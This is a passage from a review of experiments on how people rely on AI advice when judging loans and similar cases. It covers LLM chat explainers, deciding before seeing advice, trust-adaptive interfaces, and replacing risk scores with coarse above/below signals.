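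The table also makes it possible to work out how often each group followed right and wrong advice. Everyone judged the same ten cases with a yes or no, so agreeing with the AI was correct on seven cases and a mistake on three. In the LLM group, the average participant agreed with 8.9 recommendations and made 6.3 correct decisions. If R is the number of right recommendations they followed and W the number of wrong ones, then

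R + W = 8.9 and R + (3 − W) = 6.3,

which gives R = 6.1 and W = 2.8. They followed 87% of the right advice and 93% of the wrong advice. The same calculation for the advice-only group gives 5.3 and 2.1, or 76% and 70%. Compared with advice alone, the LLM agent added 0.8 correct decisions per person and cost 0.7, so accuracy hardly moved.

Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on the model's accuracy. If people kept following right and wrong advice at these rates, reviewers with the LLM agent would make better decisions than reviewers with advice alone whenever the model was right more than about 67% of the time. The experiment set its accuracy at 70%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, reviewers with the agent would get about 79% of cases right, and reviewers with advice alone about 71%. But a lender with such a model could get 90% right by using it without a reviewer.

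Each participant's RSR score comes from at most three decisions, because the AI was wrong on only three applications and RSR counts only those that the participant first got right. With about 60 people in each group, the fall from 0.57 to 0.11 is too large to be explained by chance, but the figures might have been quite different if the AI had been wrong on three other applications.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 57 people who checked alerts about attacks on drones. However, its means, standard deviations and test statistics for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR are identical to those that He and colleagues published for the advice-only, dashboard and LLM groups, so it can't count as an independent replication.

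The explanations also took time. Participants with the LLM agent spent 40 minutes longer than those with advice alone, or about four minutes more per application, though they probably spent some of that time learning the interface and waiting for replies. At that rate, a loan officer would need more than two and a half extra hours to review forty applications, with no gain in accuracy.

### What people said about their trust

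He and colleagues measured trust on three questionnaire scales: how understandable and predictable the system was, how reliable and competent it was, and general trust in it. Participants with the dashboard or either scripted chat rated the system significantly higher than the advice-only group did on the first scale, but not on the other two. The dashboard and chat groups did not differ significantly from each other on any scale. The paper's abstract says the chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference is significant in the results.

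The LLM group did not report significantly more trust than the advice-only group on any scale, but its members were the most likely to give up correct answers.

Studies that measure only reported trust are weak evidence of whether an interface is safe. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had 15 people play a loan approval game with one of four displays. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important attributes, 3.87 with a more detailed account and 4.22 with an interactive version that participants could question. The differences were statistically significant (p < .05), but each group had only about four people.

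The more serious problem is that the paper gives no figures for reliance or accuracy. Each participant used one model that was right about 90% of the time and another, deliberately made worse, that was right about 65% of the time. The software logged every decision, so Sunny could have compared how often people followed each model. Sunny does report that participants accepted the worse model more readily when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. Sunny treats this as a sign that people value a transparent process, but it could just as well be a warning for lenders, because being easier to question did not make the model more accurate.

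### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the overreliance comes from an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that people think they understand a system better than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who named the illusion, found that people rated their understanding of things like tides and rainbows lower after having to explain them.

One suspected cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how it works. A reviewer who learns that credit history and income drove a prediction may feel that they understand the model, yet have no idea how much income would make up for a bad credit history.

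Psychologists detect the illusion by looking for a gap between two ratings. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) describes a version in which people rate how well they could explain something, then write the explanation and rate it.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for a similar drop in a lending task, using the same public dataset as He and colleagues. Their participants, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, played private lenders on a fictional platform and studied 16 loan requests in a table shaded to show each attribute's SHAP value. After the researchers tested them on the model, participants felt they understood it less well. So the illusion seems to arise when lay people read SHAP explanations of loans. Chromik and colleagues were studying understanding, though, and their result doesn't show that the illusion leads people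 to accept bad advice.

He and colleagues studied reliance but didn't take the second rating, so their evidence for the illusion is indirect. Participants who said the explanations had improved their understanding of the influential attributes tended to have a lower RSR (correlation −0.29). The correlation could have other causes. People who are inclined to trust automation may both praise the explanations and follow the advice, and He and colleagues found that this inclination was related to both. Participants also gave their ratings at the end, when those who had followed the AI throughout had some reason to say that it made sense to them.

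Another of their results is harder to explain by an illusion of understanding. He and colleagues tested understanding objectively by checking how well each participant's top three attributes matched the ones that mattered most to the model. If false understanding caused overreliance, people who did well on this test should have been better at keeping their correct answers. They also had a lower RSR (−0.30), however, although their decisions were more accurate overall. Perhaps people who weigh the same attributes as the model also find its mistakes convincing.

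The LLM group did worst on this objective test, which fits the idea that fluent answers hide gaps in understanding. But fluency wasn't the only difference between the LLM agent and the scripted chats. Participants in the LLM group typed about three messages per application, and some asked the agent directly whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. An answer based on the same model would add no new evidence, but it could feel like a second opinion. They also used the chart of general effects much less often (3.6 times per person, against about 14 in the scripted chats) and used explanations about the particular applicant more. An illusion of understanding is a reasonable explanation of these results, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

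*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) shows how this kind of misunderstanding can form. In interviews, the researchers gave nine lay people three explanations of one applicant's score for a higher credit card limit, and asked questions that only some of the explanations could answer. The participants rarely said that an explanation lacked the information they needed. For example, seven took the attributes in a counterfactual to be the most important ones for the original score, although a counterfactual shows only what would have to change to get a different score.

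Showing all three explanations together on a dashboard did not reliably correct such mistakes. Participants tended to stick with the chart they found most intuitive and read the others as confirming it. An ordinary chat assistant did not reliably help either, because it gave a suitable explanation without telling participants what was wrong with their first reading.

Xuan and colleagues then built an assistant that tells the user why the current explanation can't answer the question, then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the assistant significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support. The study measured comprehension, and nobody yet knows whether such an assistant would help a loan reviewer reject bad advice.

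### Persuasive wording and a sense of responsibility

He and colleagues also describe dashboards and chats as persuasive technology. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a lender could solve overreliance by making the assistant's wording more neutral. In the study, 320 people judged either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from the LLM GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three quarters of them also saw a written explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

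The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = .44). Only the neutral version clearly raised reliance above the level with the prediction alone (p = .03). The most persuasive version had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong, even though participants learned the right answer after every case. A plain paragraph of reasons may be enough to make people defer, in which case toning down the language won't help much.

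In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) propose that explanations also make people feel that the AI is responsible for the outcome. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could revise their answers after seeing a model's advice. About half of them also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers altered the model's input data so that its advice was right only half the time. On average, each participant gave up a right answer for wrong advice once and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall.

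Participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. After controlling for these beliefs, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people examine advice but also encourage them to defer to it.

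This is plausible, but the experiment randomised only whether people saw an explanation. The other links are correlations with answers participants gave after making all their decisions, and someone who has repeatedly deferred to the AI may well hold it responsible afterwards. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was also much weaker than the theory suggests, at 0.105, which is not statistically significant with 200 people. So the study may help explain why some people defer more than others, but it is not good evidence that adding explanations made people defer more.

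### Can a chat assistant help people find errors?

People can sometimes improve on a model when they know the subject and the model's mistakes follow a pattern. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues asked 42 people to forecast hourly bike rentals with a model they had deliberately trained on too little data. Among other errors, it predicted more rentals in strong winds. Everyone had charts of how each factor affected the forecast and practised with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong. Some participants could also question an LLM assistant, while the rest had a fixed page of questions and answers.

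On new cases, the participants were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model by 121. The assistant made no significant difference, as people who had used it were off by 101 rentals on average and those with the fixed page by 98. The two groups were also about equally good at identifying where the model went wrong (34% and 31% correct).

These are preliminary results from a small sample, and many participants may have made little use of the assistant. The task was also easier to check than a loan application. Most people know that fewer cyclists go out in strong winds, which helps them notice errors, but a mistaken loan refusal is seldom so obvious.

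## Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice

Besides adding explanations or a chat assistant, a lender can change when the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation. In a one-step workflow, the recommendation is already there when the reviewer opens the application, so a busy reviewer can accept it after barely looking at the file. In a two-step workflow, the reviewer enters a decision without help, then sees the recommendation and can keep or change the decision. The argument for two steps is that reviewers have to read the file before deciding, and then have their own answer to compare with the AI's.

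Researchers often ask people to decide once before seeing advice and again afterward, simply to measure reliance. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this procedure, called the judge-advisor system, as classic. Everyone in the chat assistant experiment decided first, and many still gave up correct answers. But the experiment had no group that saw the advice before making any decision, so it can't show whether deciding first helped.

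### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Doctors, for example, use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", or make themselves rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argue that people rarely weigh each explanation on its merits and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of its competence, so a better explanation won't help if people don't think about it.

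In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs showed the same explanation, but participants first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

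| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% (p = .003), but on meals where the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the meals. Since the AI was right on three quarters of them, the averages imply that accuracy on meals where it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Apparently, forcing also led participants to reject more good advice.

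Later papers cite this experiment as evidence for two-step workflows, though the 48% is an average over all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three, but this doesn't show that deciding first works on its own.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they were using an interface they liked and trusted more. A lender that let its staff choose the interface might therefore end up with the one that helps them least when the AI is wrong. With forcing, people with high and low need for cognition both became better at finding the right ingredient, but only those with a high need for cognition benefited significantly when the task included choosing the best replacement.

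### A direct comparison of one step and two

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested the two workflows on a task more like lending. They recruited 300 people online, 298 of whom finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, participants saw a table of grades, exams passed, family background, tuition payments and debt, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. The office could offer extra support to students they expected to drop out.

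A simulated AI gave a forecast for each of the 15 students and was right on 11 (73%), slightly more often than participants were on their own (67%). About half the participants used each workflow, and about half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three attributes that best supported the forecast. Nobody learned the right answer after a case.

The two-step workflow increased overreliance, multiplying the odds of agreeing with wrong advice by about 1.6 (log-odds 0.46, p = .001). The increase appeared both with and without explanations.

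Across both workflows, participants agreed with 73.3% of the forecasts and were right in 73% of cases. By the same arithmetic as in the chat assistant experiment, they followed about nine of the 11 correct forecasts and two of the four wrong ones. If overreliance averaged about 50%, an odds ratio of 1.6 would mean roughly 45% with one step and 55% with two. Overall agreement rose much less (log-odds 0.18, p = .06), so most of the extra agreement seems to have been agreement with wrong forecasts. The two-step group also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8 for the one-step group.

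These participants were not especially deferential, switching 34.7% of the time when the AI contradicted their first answer. Some of the overreliance must also have come from people who had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its forecast. Spillner and colleagues give one switch rate for right and wrong advice combined, so it's unclear how often people abandoned a correct answer. Everyone judged the same students, so the result depends on four wrong forecasts.

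Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had put time into their own choice were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Perhaps having to commit made them notice how unsure they were. The experiment doesn't test either idea, but it does count against the objection that participants didn't care. Careless people in the two-step group could have clicked through with their first answer, which would have lowered overreliance.

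### What people said about their trust

The workflow had no overall effect on reported trust, but it changed how explanations affected trust. In the two-step group, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. In the one-step group, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without (p < .01 for the interaction). Earlier studies may have disagreed about whether explanations raise trust partly because they used different workflows. Overreliance did not show this pattern, and explanations had no significant effect on it.

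Reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate. Differences in trust therefore account for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Participants who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it about as much as everyone else.

### Why the experiments disagree

The AI's accuracy can't explain much of the difference between the two experiments' results, because it was 75% in one and 73% in the other. Differences in what the comparison groups saw don't explain it well either. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with advice that came with an explanation, but Spillner and colleagues also found more overreliance with two steps in the groups that saw explanations.

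The kind of mistake seems more important. In the meal task, the AI failed to recognise an ingredient that was visible on the plate. Someone who looked at the picture first could see the rice and then notice that the AI had missed it. But a reviewer can't see a student's or a borrower's future in a table of data. Deciding first may therefore help reviewers catch errors they can check, such as a misread payslip, but do little to help them catch a mistaken forecast.

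The number of possible answers also affects how often a person's own mistakes match the AI's. Someone who makes a mistake when choosing alone among ten ingredients will often pick a different wrong answer from the AI's, but when there are only two options, every unaided mistake on a case the AI got wrong counts as agreement with it.

The usual argument for having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may read the file with it in mind, while one who decides first is anchored to their own answer. Reviewers who decide first should therefore agree with the AI less often. Spillner and colleagues cite a study of veterinary radiologists that found this, but their own study found the opposite, so anchoring is at most part of the explanation.

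Results in other fields are just as mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on diabetes prediction in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and none of the three forcing interventions reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

Only one of these comparisons used loans. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, lay people estimated default risk slightly more accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. The result doesn't show whether deciding first makes a reviewer less likely to approve or refuse a loan on bad advice.

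A lender could still use two steps on a sample of old loans to learn how its reviewers handle advice. Spillner and colleagues recommend something similar, with two steps for studying a system and possibly one for daily use.

### Confidence figures, questions and track records

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six other ways an interface can prompt thought, using a task about planning meals for people with diabetes. They were a written explanation, a visual explanation, confidence figures, a request for the participant's own confidence, questions from the AI, and a chart of how well the AI and the participant had done so far. The 108 participants, 18 for each mechanism, answered 20 questions three times: alone, with the AI's suggestion, and with the suggestion plus one mechanism.

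All participants decided before they saw the AI's advice, but this did little to protect them from wrong advice. In 203 cases, participants were right at first and the AI then suggested a wrong answer. They ended up wrong in 94 of these (46%). When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they corrected their answer at a similar rate, in 200 of 481 cases (42%).

The paper is inconsistent about which mechanisms improved accuracy. Both the abstract and the detailed results list confidence figures, but the abstract also lists written explanations and the performance chart, while the detailed results section lists visual explanations and reports only a borderline effect for the chart. Questions from the AI and requests for the participant's own confidence are the most obvious attempts to make people think, but they did not significantly improve accuracy. With 18 people per mechanism, the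 study could easily have missed a useful effect.

### Adapting the interface to the reviewer's trust

Slowing down every decision wastes time when the reviewer is already sceptical. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested intervening only when a person's trust in the AI was very high or very low. Lay people answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, in sequences of 30 problems. Each person decided, saw the AI's answer and confidence, decided again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

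Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. With low trust they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the experiments, the correlation between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust level and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Their figures can therefore be consistent with the much lower correlation of 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found. Trust can have a clear effect on average and still be a poor predictor of what a particular reviewer will do.

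The adaptive interface added reasons in favour of the AI's answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. In a test on science questions with a real language model, 30 people used the adaptive version and 30 used the ordinary one. Overreliance at high trust was 42% with the adaptive version and 56% with the ordinary one, while underreliance at low trust was 44% with the adaptive version and 65% with the ordinary one. Showing these kinds of explanation all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

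A forced ten-second pause after the advice appeared also reduced overreliance when trust was high, at least on the science questions. Showing the message "AI is thinking" before the advice when trust was low did not help.

No one in these experiments judged loans, and a lender would have trouble copying the method. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which underwriters would soon tire of. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from earlier decisions, but their estimates were too poor to identify moments of high or low trust reliably. Their participants learned immediately whether the AI had been right, which underwriters can't. High trust also isn't necessarily a mistake if the model is much better than the reviewer.

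### Better AI and less attention

Reviewers may also pay less attention because the AI is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows why with a simple model. A reviewer gains 1 for a correct decision and loses C by checking the case. The model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, so checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C. If C is 0.2 and the AI has a 25% chance of being wrong, the reviewer checks and always decides correctly. If the chance is 15%, the reviewer accepts the advice and is wrong 15% of the time, so the better AI leads to worse decisions.

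Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based on mathematical ability. The applications came from a survey that had measured this ability. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback on the first 12 applications. The table gives estimates for the remaining 32, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

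| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly paid more attention, spending about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% version. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made recruiters less accurate, but the difference of one percentage point in correct decisions is far from significant (p = .52). The difference approaches significance only when measured on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it (p = .05 to .06).

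It is also doubtful that overreliance was the problem here. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have got 85% right if they had accepted all its recommendations. They rejected about a quarter of them and got 74% right, so their rejections introduced more errors than they corrected. A lender in that position would do better to get reviewers to overrule the model less often, or more selectively, than to make them spend longer on each file.

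*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, a 2026 experiment by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, tested whether people notice when an AI's score is wrong. For each of six applicants, the 218 participants read a CV and saw an AI's rating out of 100, then rated how well the applicant suited an office job. The AI's rating was accurate for three applicants and 40 points too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of what had raised or lowered the AI's rating.

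People seemed to notice which scores were inaccurate, since their own ratings were on average 27 points away from those scores and 15 points away from the accurate ones. But correcting the error required a 40-point change, and moving away from the accurate scores mostly made the ratings worse. Hunsicker and colleagues think anchoring on the AI's number is part of the reason.

The bar charts made participants stay closer to the inaccurate scores (p = .003), even though the charts contained evidence that the scores were wrong. For example, one chart counted English skills against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English, so a reviewer could have caught the error by comparing the chart with the CV. Participants who saw the charts also felt that they understood the system better.

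Neither hiring experiment involved loans, and Hunsicker and colleagues did not ask participants for their own rating before showing them the AI's rating. Still, their result suggests that in lending, a first judgement might be most useful when the AI gives a repayment score rather than a yes-or-no recommendation. A wrong score can pull a reviewer's estimate part of the way towards it, even if the reviewer never decides to accept it.

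## Replacing a precise risk score with a simple signal

A lender can also change how much of the AI's score the reviewer sees. Instead of "72% likely to repay", the screen might show only that the applicant's score is above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this calibrated coarsening. The signal is coarse because many scores produce the same message, and calibrated because a rule sets the cut-off. The reviewer knows the cut-off and still makes the final decision. Lenders already use coarse signals, such as the four possible results from Desktop Underwriter, but designers often choose the bands by intuition.

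Hiding information can't help a reviewer who weighs all the evidence correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that AI advice can worsen decisions when people treat overlapping information as independent. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) considers people who rationally choose how much effort to put into a case. With only two possible outcomes, such as repayment and default, AI advice never makes their decisions worse on average, not counting the effort itself. So if reviewers decide more accurately with a coarse signal than with the full score, it is probably because they make mistakes in using the score.

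### How less information can help

Dreyfuss and Hoong illustrate these mistakes with a model from the economist Grether (1992). It uses odds, which are the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default:

repayment odds = prior odds × reviewer's evidence × (AI's evidence)^α

The prior odds are the odds that applicants in general will repay. Evidence of 3 means that a finding is three times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default, and evidence of 1/2 means it is half as common. The reviewer's evidence includes only information in the file that the AI's score doesn't already reflect. The exponent α is the weight the reviewer gives the AI. It is 1 when that weight is correct, below 1 when it is too low (automation neglect) and above 1 when it is too high (automation bias).

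Suppose the prior odds of repayment are even, the reviewer's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and the AI's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. The correct odds are 1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, or a repayment probability of 0.60. If the lender gains as much from a good loan as it loses on a bad one, the reviewer should approve the loan. A reviewer who raises the AI's likelihood ratio to the power α = 0.5 instead gets odds of 1/2 × √3 = 0.87, or a probability of 0.46, and refuses the loan.

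Now suppose the screen shows only that the score is above a cut-off, and that the AI's evidence behind this message is equally likely to be 3 or 12. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that the reviewer averages the two probabilities they would have reached if shown each score.

| Repayment probability | AI evidence 3 | AI evidence 12 | "Above the cut-off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
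| Reviewer with α = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Reviewer with α = 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The reviewer with an α of 0.5 now approves both applicants, which is correct. The stronger applicant raises the average enough that the reviewer also approves the weaker one.

The bottom row shows how this can go wrong. A reviewer with an α of 0.3 would refuse the weaker applicant and approve the stronger one with the full score, but would refuse both with the coarse signal. The lender would need a higher cut-off for someone who neglects the AI this much, so that "above" covers mostly strong cases.

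Coarsening can also correct automation bias. Suppose a reviewer has an α of 2 and the reviewer's own evidence is again 1/2. If the AI's evidence is 1.5, the correct probability is 0.43, but the reviewer estimates 0.53 and approves the loan. Now suppose the interface shows only "below the cut-off", both for this case and for an equally likely one in which the AI's evidence is 1/2. The reviewer's average estimate over the two cases is 0.32, so the reviewer correctly refuses both.

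There is some evidence of automation neglect outside lending. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and other colleagues, which found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight because they underestimated how precise the predictions were. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), an interview with Moehring, describes the results of giving AI to radiologists and fact-checkers as disappointing.

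The fact-checkers in the newer experiment also responded too weakly to the AI, but for a different reason. They gave the AI's prediction about the right weight but were overconfident in their own evidence. In the example, a reviewer who squares their own evidence of 1/2 gets odds of 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, or a probability of 0.43. This reviewer wrongly refuses the weaker applicant. Pooling the two cases raises the reviewer's average to 0.59, so the same signal works for both kinds of mistake. This helps in practice because a lender rarely knows exactly why its reviewers disregard the model.

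### Choosing the cut-off

If the lender knew the reviewer's own evidence on each application, it could choose a separate cut-off for each one. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a binary signal would then always beat the full score for a reviewer who weighs evidence wrongly. In practice the lender doesn't know this evidence, so it needs one cut-off for all applications.

The proposed AI-only boundary is the score at which someone who knew only the AI's score would be indifferent between approving and refusing a loan. If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing cost the same, the boundary is a 50% probability of repayment.

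The AI-only boundary is close to the best single cut-off under two main conditions. First, small changes in the cut-off must have little effect on who follows the signal. This is plausible, because few reviewers would treat "above 50" differently from "above 52". Second, the applications on which reviewers follow the signal must be similar, on average, to all applications with scores near the cut-off. This fails if, for example, reviewers approve everyone who makes a strong impression, whatever the signal. The signal then affects only applicants who make a weaker impression, and a somewhat higher cut-off would suit them better. If reviewers have no useful information beyond the AI's score, the second condition holds automatically.

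The theory identifies a good cut-off, but it doesn't prove that a single cut-off is better than the full score. Some reviewers will make better decisions with the signal and others will make worse ones, depending on their own evidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat the net effect as a question for experiments.

Unequal payoffs move the boundary because they change the repayment probability at which approving a loan breaks even. If a repaid loan earns 10 and a default loses 40, that probability is 40/(10 + 40) = 0.8.

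Such a lender should set the cut-off at 80%, so an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would get a "below" message. The message is a sensible recommendation, but a reviewer would be wrong to read it as "will probably default".

### The experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea in October and November 2024 on US loan officers, underwriters and loan processors with an average of 12 years' experience. The 149 participants who completed the study began by practising on ten applications without AI. They then judged ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order. They had no AI in one condition and saw the full score from 0 to 100 in another. In each of the other three, they learned only whether the score was above a set threshold, which was 30, 50 or 70.

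The screen showed the loan amount and yearly payment, along with the applicant's age, time in their current job, income and three credit scores. The model, trained on 300,000 Home Credit applications, received this information and much more. Participants could read how the AI worked, how accurate it was and what the cut-off meant. For each applicant, they estimated how likely the person was to repay on time, then approved or refused the loan.

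| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The 50% signal split applications where the AI would if it decided alone, because correct decisions on good and bad loans earned the same bonus. It outperformed the full score by 4 percentage points and no AI by 6. Specialists also took about 43 seconds per application with it, roughly 7% less than with the full score (p = .042). Neither the full score nor the signals at 30% and 70% were significantly better than no AI. Simplifying the score is therefore not enough on its own, and a badly placed cut-off can discard useful information from the model.

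Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. Even with the best signal, specialists did eight percentage points worse than the AI alone. They generally followed the 50% signal when their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and otherwise followed their own view.

The evidence that the simple signal beats no AI is stronger than the evidence that it beats the full score. Its lead over the full score falls from 4.0 to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications each specialist saw, though it remains significant. Dreyfuss and Hoong also repeated the analysis without the participants recruited on Upwork and Prolific, two general online work platforms. In this smaller sample, the lead was again 4.0 points but no longer significant at the 5% level, and it fell to 1.8 points after the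 same adjustment. The standard errors may also be too small, because they are about the size expected if all 7,450 decisions were independent, although each person made 50 of them.

In one in ten cases, specialists saw the AI's output before the application. This didn't significantly change how often they approved loans or their average repayment estimates. However, Dreyfuss and Hoong don't report whether it changed how often specialists followed wrong advice, which is the main question about asking reviewers to decide first.

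### Fewer good borrowers refused

Most of the improvement came from approving more people who would repay. Specialists refused 26% of good borrowers without AI, 23% with the full score and 17% with the 50% signal. They approved 44% of defaulting borrowers without AI, 44% with the full score and 41% with the 50% signal. These rates come from Dreyfuss and Hoong's breakdown of right and wrong decisions, which covers about four fifths of the decisions with AI. Because of selective labels, a lender could not see most of this benefit in its own records.

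The signal helped most when the model was unsure. For scores from 34 to 66, specialists were right 66% of the time with the signal, 58% with the full score and 61% without AI. A score of 58 may make a reviewer hesitate, whereas "above 50" points clearly to approval. The confidence figures that lay people relied on heavily in Cau and Spano's experiment have a similar effect. The two-way signal hides how sure the model is, which is useful if reviewers give a score of 58 too little weight, but it also means they can't tell when the model is almost undecided and the file deserves a closer look.

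A signal that makes people follow the AI more should also make them follow more of its mistakes. The breakdown allows a partial check of this for applicants with scores of 67 or more. Every cut-off except 70 favours approving these applicants, so the model's mistakes are the borrowers who default. Specialists approved 74% of these defaulters without AI, 88% with the full score and 81% with the 50% signal. They approved 78%, 87% and 87%, respectively, of the borrowers who repaid. Both displays seem to have increased overreliance compared with no AI, and there is no sign that the signal was worse than the score. But the defaulter figures come from only about 100 decisions in each condition.

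The danger is greater for scores just above or below 50, where the signal does most to make the advice look stronger and the model is wrong most often. Dreyfuss and Hoong don't analyse right and wrong advice separately in that range. Specialists usually estimated the chance of repayment before seeing the AI's advice, so the data could be used to measure how often they gave up a correct first judgement, but the paper doesn't report this.

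The headline result could even arise without any improvement in judgement. If specialists followed the AI in about six more cases out of every 100, chosen at random, and the AI was right 82% of the time, they would follow about five more correct recommendations and one more wrong one, for a net gain of four points. That gain is still worth having, but if a model was wrong more often than right about some group of applicants, the same extra compliance would make decisions about that group worse.

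### Who benefited

Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the 50% signal helped men much more than women. After adjusting for the applications each person saw, it improved accuracy over no AI by 9.5 points for men and 2.6 for women. Compared with the full score, the signal improved accuracy by 4.8 points for men and 1.4 for women, but this difference between men and women was not statistically significant.

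The raw averages for the decisions in the breakdown show the opposite pattern when the signal is compared with the full score. Women went from 68.8% with the full score to 74.8% with the signal, a gain of 6.0 points, while men went from 71.4% to 75.1%, a gain of 3.7. Because the result reverses depending on the adjustment, it is a poor basis for giving men and women different screens, which would also raise obvious legal problems.

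The results for experience are similar. The adjusted gain over no AI was 7.2 points for less experienced specialists and 3.7 for more experienced ones, but the difference was not significant. In the raw averages, the signal beat the full score by 5.4 points among less experienced specialists and 4.7 among more experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe an eight-point gap in accuracy between the two groups without AI, but the raw averages are about one point apart (67.4% and 68.5%).

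Differences in automation neglect, the tendency to give an AI's advice less weight than a human's, fit the theory better. To measure this tendency, participants were asked two versions of a question about a defective bicycle, one with a human inspector and one with an equally accurate AI inspector. Among participants who gave the AI relatively little weight, accuracy on loans rose from 68.5% with the full score to 75.3% with the signal. The other participants were about as accurate with the full score (74.1%) as with the signal (73.7%).

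We would expect this pattern if the signal works by counteracting automation neglect, but the evidence is only suggestive. The paper reports the difference between the groups as highly significant, but the groups' standard errors imply a p-value close to .05, and the researchers also compared several other pairs of groups.

### Personalised cut-offs

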